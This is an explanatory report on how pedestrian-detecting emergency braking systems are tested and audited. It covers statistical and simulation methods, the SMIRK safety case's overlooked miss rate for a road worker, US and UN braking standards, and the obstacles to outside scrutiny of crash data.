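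This estimates the average well, but it doesn't show the 10% miss rate for children found in the same test. A developer who wants to protect every group should therefore also report the rates before weighting. Choosing the weights requires knowing how common each group is in traffic, and no weight can correct for a group that the test left out. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that uses importance sampling to shorten road tests in this way. They also warn that a route with frequent failures may only be correlated with the real cause.

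Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often something worse will happen, much as engineers estimate how often rare floods occur from records of ordinary high water. In studies of collision risk, it needed far less driving than the standard test. The results depend strongly on the chosen measure of danger. A measure based on the car's own object list would be useless for blind spots because the list omits anyone the car missed, so the analysis would need the real distance to that person from another source.

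Simulation offers almost unlimited trials. Developers commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software, which can work if the sensors stay the same, because a different camera, or the same camera in another position, would have recorded different data. Fully simulated scenes depend on models of the sensors and the surroundings, which Betschinske and colleagues consider not yet accurate enough to replace road tests.

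Comparing simulated and real trials of the same scenes can show how far to trust the simulator. The real miss rate cannot exceed the simulated one by more than the share of scenes in which the simulated detector finds the person and the real one does not:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + share of scenes with a real miss only

A million simulated trials without a miss bring the simulated miss rate close to zero, but the real system may still miss in scenes where the simulated one does not. Limiting the share of such scenes to 1% takes 299 real trials in which this never happens. If those trials contain no misses at all, they already show a real miss rate below 1% without any simulation. Simulation therefore saves real trials only if the engineers can argue that the simulator is equally accurate in conditions where they have not compared it with real trials.

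## Safety cases, legal tests and outside audit

Outsiders can rely on test results only if they can check how the developer obtained them. Developers assemble their evidence in a safety case, which they usually keep private. Regulators and rating bodies mostly use track tests, which outsiders can repeat without the maker's help but which cover few kinds of people and few conditions. Safety cases and track tests can both miss blind spots. The best-documented public safety case for a pedestrian detector lists every requirement as met, although its own tables show a high miss rate for a road worker. The US braking standard includes no tests in rain, under street lights or with a child at night.

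### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the safety case for SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Markus Borg and colleagues, from a Swedish research institute and several engineering firms, also released the software and 185 gigabytes of test images. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that builds the safety argument in six stages and requires 34 pieces of evidence.

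SMIRK's radar first checks for an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds. A camera detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If it reports one, a "safety cage" rejects the detection if that part of the image differs too much from the training images. The cage can reject a false alarm or a real pedestrian, but it cannot add a pedestrian the detector missed.

The main claim is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The claim is limited to an operational design domain of rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and speeds up to 70 km/h. The team divided the claim into measurable requirements, and engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on separate images.

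| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows are shares of all images, including some without a pedestrian. The detector met the limit on false alarms only with the cage, but with the cage it no longer met the last requirement. That requirement is that 99% of sequences must be free of repeated misses, but the paper reports a pass because its results use a limit of 3%, a change it does not explain.

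The data requirements called for every type of pedestrian in the domain, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and fair representation of gender and age. The simulator offered eight human figures, including one child and one road worker. The child made up 12.5% of the data, close to the share of under-20s among pedestrians killed in Sweden (12%), so the data as a whole was balanced by age. But the team kept each figure in only one part of the data, so that the detector could not memorise it, and trained the detector on two men and one woman, with no children.

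Three figures remained for the final verification, each in about 67,600 images at all distances:

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Road worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

When SMIRK missed the child, the child was usually more than 80 metres away, where the requirements no longer apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.6% of images. The paper calls children the most troublesome subset but shows that SMIRK meets its main limits for them too.

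The paper does not discuss the result for the road worker, which its table lists under "males" because he was the only adult man in the verification data. The cage wrongly rejected 2,762 detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. Every pedestrian followed the same scripted movements, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,000 close-range images that show a pedestrian. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of the close-range images of him, above the 7% limit. The combined miss rate was only 3.2% because SMIRK rarely missed the other two pedestrians.

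The cage was trained on people in ordinary clothes, so it may have classed his work clothes as unfamiliar, though the paper does not test this. In operation, the cage also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so one wrong rejection lasts for the rest of the approach.

The team rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking as very hard to control. These ratings are a reason to accept a strict cage in a car with an attentive driver. That reason would not apply in a driverless car, so the developers would have to choose the cage's threshold again.

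Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. The team ran 25 simulated approaches to a pedestrian and repeated them with slightly changed values. SMIRK braked every time. In the original 25 approaches, it hit the pedestrian only twice, both times when the pedestrian started just 15 or 20 metres ahead. Only four of the 25 approaches involved the road worker, which makes eight with the repeats. If the cage rejected him in 9% of approaches, eight independent tests would still all succeed 47% of the time.

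The safety case leaves other questions open. The team has not systematically analysed how the argument would apply to a real car. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, so the tests could not show whether the radar has trouble detecting small bodies. The paper gives percentages without confidence intervals, and its 202,712 verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scripted scenes with only three human figures. Outsiders can see these gaps, and the result for the road worker, because the team published its results by subgroup. They could not have found them if a company had published only the first table.

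### What UL 4600 asks of perception

UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The developer has to state what the perception system must recognise, argue that its misses and false alarms are acceptable throughout the operational design domain, and justify the training and test data. The standard does not set a minimum recall. It lists hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider, and calls for in-service measurements that would reveal false assumptions in the safety case.

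UL 4600 is more flexible than a track test because an assessor can ask about reflective clothing even if no regulation mentions it. But the result depends on what the assessor asks and is able to see. An assessor who saw only SMIRK's overall results would have no reason to ask about the road worker. AMLAS and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 add more detailed steps for learned components, but they too leave the developer to choose the subgroups and the acceptable miss rates.

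### The US standard for automatic braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets a pass mark that every maker has to meet. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, it applies to vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms and requires pedestrian AEB to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the track tests, the car must not touch the dummy at any speed in these ranges:

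| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

"Day" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, not counting light from the car's own headlights. The dark tests take place once with low beams and once with high beams. The dummies, which a separate federal regulation specifies, wear a black shirt and blue trousers, like those in the regular IIHS night tests.

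These tests would catch some of the known blind spots. A car like the Honda CR-V in the IIHS clothing experiment, which did not slow for a dummy in black on an unlit road with low beams, would fail. Other blind spots would escape:

| Blind spot | Would the standard catch it? |
|---|---|
| Adult in dark clothes on an unlit road | Yes |
| Child in daylight | Yes, up to 50 km/h |
| Child at night | No |
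| Reflective clothing | No |
| Night-time street lighting | No |
| Low sun ahead of the car | No, the test rules exclude it |
| Rain or fog | No, the test rules exclude them |
| Wheelchair user | No |
| Dirt on a sensor | Partly, because the car must warn the driver |

The gap for street lighting is large. NHTSA states in its final rule, included with the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), that 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. According to IIHS and HLDI, 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads. The figures come from different years, but together they suggest that around two in five pedestrian deaths happen at night where there is some lighting.

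The standard could still protect these people if a car that copes with an unlit road always does at least as well under street lamps. That is worth testing rather than assuming, because more light did not always help in the IIHS experiment when the dummy wore white.

The standard also limits needless braking, using two daylight tests at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Neither test includes reflective signs or posts at night, so the standard does not test whether a car that detects people in reflective clothing also brakes needlessly for road signs.

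### The automakers' objections and the deadline

In 2024, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large car makers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. NHTSA (2024) describes their arguments and its replies. The Alliance called the ban on any contact impractical for the fleet as a whole. In NHTSA's tests of 2023 models, only one car could avoid the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and it did not succeed in every run of the hardest scenario. NHTSA replied that the car had not been designed for the standard and cost less than the market average. It also pointed to rapid progress in an IIHS test at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year.

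The manufacturers also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs, as the older brake standard permits in some tests. The Alliance noted that the brake standard tests only the brakes, whereas the new one also depends on a perception system. The Alliance's point about variability is fair, but allowing failed runs would hide the kind of failure the test should find. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five on average has an 85% chance of passing a five-out-of-seven rule and a 21% chance of completing seven runs without contact. NHTSA rejected the request, along with one to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

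In January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, and that it was still on hold in April 2026. The paper quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, as saying that the standard would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

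Large manufacturers must currently comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Although NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the extension is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. The agency says it proposed the delay because 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in early tests. It also wants data on needless braking and proposes a procedure for checking that cars detect their own malfunctions.

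In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous for everyone on the road. The group found the delay especially puzzling because the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

The test results support both sides to some extent. They suggest that many makers would struggle to meet the standard today, but the original deadline is almost three years away. They also show that poor detection in the dark, the problem the standard was meant to solve, is still common in new cars. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

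### Consumer ratings and UN rules

Safety ratings can change faster than laws. Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018, and carmakers want high ratings because buyers compare them. But a car doesn't have to pass these tests to be sold. The tests also use dummies in ordinary dark clothes, so they would have missed the failures that ADAC found when it put reflective clothing on a child dummy.

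Shepardson (2025) reported that the US regulator NHTSA had postponed new consumer ratings, including one for pedestrian AEB, from the 2026 to the 2027 model year. Car makers had complained that the agency had not published all the test procedures.

Many countries outside the United States apply UN vehicle regulations. Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars, tests pedestrian braking only in daylight, so it would miss every blind spot that occurs only at night. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a lane on motorway-like roads, and requires them to avoid a pedestrian who walks across in plain view at up to 5 km/h. A test of this requirement, like a US track test, would catch a detector that fails on the chosen dummy but would miss one that fails only on people dressed differently.

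Regulation 157 requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept in addition to the physical tests. The UN's work on broader rules for automated driving extends this approach. It combines a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management with simulation, track tests, road tests and reports from vehicles in service. An auditor could therefore ask about a child in reflective clothing even if no track test includes one. But if the rules do not name the subgroups to check, two auditors may ask different questions and approve cars with very different blind spots.

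### Why a dark test piece works for laser scanners

Factories have long used sensors to protect people from machines, such as safety laser scanners that can stop a robot when someone enters a protected area. A scanner sends out light pulses and measures how long they take to return, without having to recognise what reflected them. The international standard for these scanners, IEC 61496-3, includes a test with a dark object that reflects only about 2% of the light. If the scanner detects that object at its maximum range, it should also detect a person in ordinary clothes, who reflects more.

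One dark object is enough for this purpose because stronger reflections are normally easier to detect. Very strong reflections can cause problems, so the standard also includes a retroreflective test piece, with material like that on high-visibility clothing. The US pedestrian tests have no equivalent.

A certification test for a learned detector needs a varied sample of people and clothes, including some the developer has not seen in advance, because engineers cannot derive a single hardest case from physics. In the IIHS experiment, the Mazda CX-5 braked best for black clothing at 20 lux, so a maker who assumed black was the hardest case and tested only that would have missed the car's failures with other clothes.

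A scanner's certificate also covers only specified objects at specified distances. It doesn't guarantee that the machine is safe, because the builder still has to place the scanner correctly and calculate how far a person can walk before the machine stops. The scanner stops the machine for a box or a pallet as well as for a person, which is often acceptable in a factory but not for a car in traffic.

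The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats some learned safety components more strictly than ordinary ones. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that contain such systems, so the maker cannot just declare that they comply. It is open to dispute whether this covers a detector that the maker trains once, because its behaviour does not evolve after the sale. If such detectors are not covered, many of the systems with the blind spots described here could avoid mandatory outside assessment.

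### What an audit would have to contain

An auditor needs results for each combination of condition and subgroup to tell whether a safety constraint protects everyone. The following example uses invented figures for a driverless car at night.

| | Adults in dark clothes | Children in reflective clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approaches tested | 299 | 299 |
| People the detector missed until too late | 0 | 12 |
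| Miss rate, 95% interval | 0–1.2% | 2.1–6.9% |
| Misses the monitor caught in time | None to catch | 3 |
| Remaining miss rate, 95% interval | 0–1.2% | 1.4–5.6% |
| Encounters per million km | 200 | 5 |

The intervals show that the detector protects these children less well than the adults, even after monitoring, but total misses also depend on how often vehicles encounter each group. With 200 encounters per million kilometres, the adults could account for up to 2.5 misses, while the children account for at most 0.3. The developer's first priority therefore depends on whether the aim is to limit total harm or to protect each group, and an auditor can see this choice only if the developer reports both miss rates and exposure.

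The auditor also has to test the monitor and the detector on the same people, because separate averages for SMIRK's detector and its safety cage would not have revealed the problem with the road worker.

Each software update can change the results, so the developer should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare them person by person. Suppose the old version misses 200 of 10,000 people. The new version finds 110 of these but misses 60 people the old one found, so it misses 150 in total. The overall miss rate has fallen, but if 40 of the 60 newly missed people are children, the update may have made the car more dangerous for children. Recordings are enough for a first comparison if the sensors have not changed. A change to the braking logic also requires new runs on a track or in a simulator.

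Finally, the auditor needs data from crashes and near misses, including the raw sensor recording, the list of detected objects, the software version and the car's speed. As with the track tests, an auditor without these records cannot tell whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but failed to brake.

None of this requires the company to publish its software. An auditor could bring unannounced dummies to a track, drive the company's car towards them and receive only the object lists and braking times. Not announcing the dummies would also protect the test from manipulation, because the company could not prepare for particular people and clothes.

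### Obstacles to outside checks

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance to NHTSA. But they can ask the agency to keep three entries confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Outsiders need these entries to look for blind spots. They may not learn that a pedestrian was crossing in fog if the description is withheld, and they can't tell whether an update solved the problem without knowing the software version.

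When The Washington Post sued for access to crash records, Tesla defended this confidentiality by arguing that competitors could use the records to judge how well each version of its technology works. That is a real commercial interest, but it does not justify withholding the records from an auditor bound to secrecy. NHTSA already receives the unredacted reports, so it could publish counts by light, weather and type of pedestrian without revealing software versions. Even unredacted reports would omit any relevant crashes the company could not find, which was a problem in the Tesla investigation.

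Fear of liability can also limit openness. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable, even though the system runs only in a simulator, so the project removed most of the information about which partner did what. A company selling real cars has much more to lose if it publishes a table showing that its detector misses children more often than adults.

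Regulators have limited capacity to do the work themselves. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The agency had also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making their safety more transparent, but withdrew it in 2026, according to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

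Comparing miss rates by age, skin tone or disability also raises a privacy problem, because someone has to label people in street recordings who never agreed to it. Labels for skin tone or wheelchair use may reveal ethnic origin or health, and European law gives special protection to data about both. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing with dummies and paid volunteers. They can also record body height and clothing instead of more sensitive features. But tests with volunteers do not show how often the car meets each group in traffic, so developers still need street data or surveys to estimate that.

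Publishing a test also encourages manufacturers to prepare for it. This is partly the purpose, because a car tuned to brake for a dummy in dark clothes will probably protect real people in dark clothes too. But the CR-V's results in the IIHS clothing experiment showed that a good rating with one outfit may not carry over to another. A tester can reduce this problem by adding a few secret combinations of body size, clothing and light level each year, while keeping the main tests fixed so that results remain comparable. Manufacturers may object that they cannot design for requirements they do not know, so a regulator could publish the full range of conditions in advance and keep only the selection secret. The US standard already does something similar with speed by requiring the car to pass at any speed within the published range.
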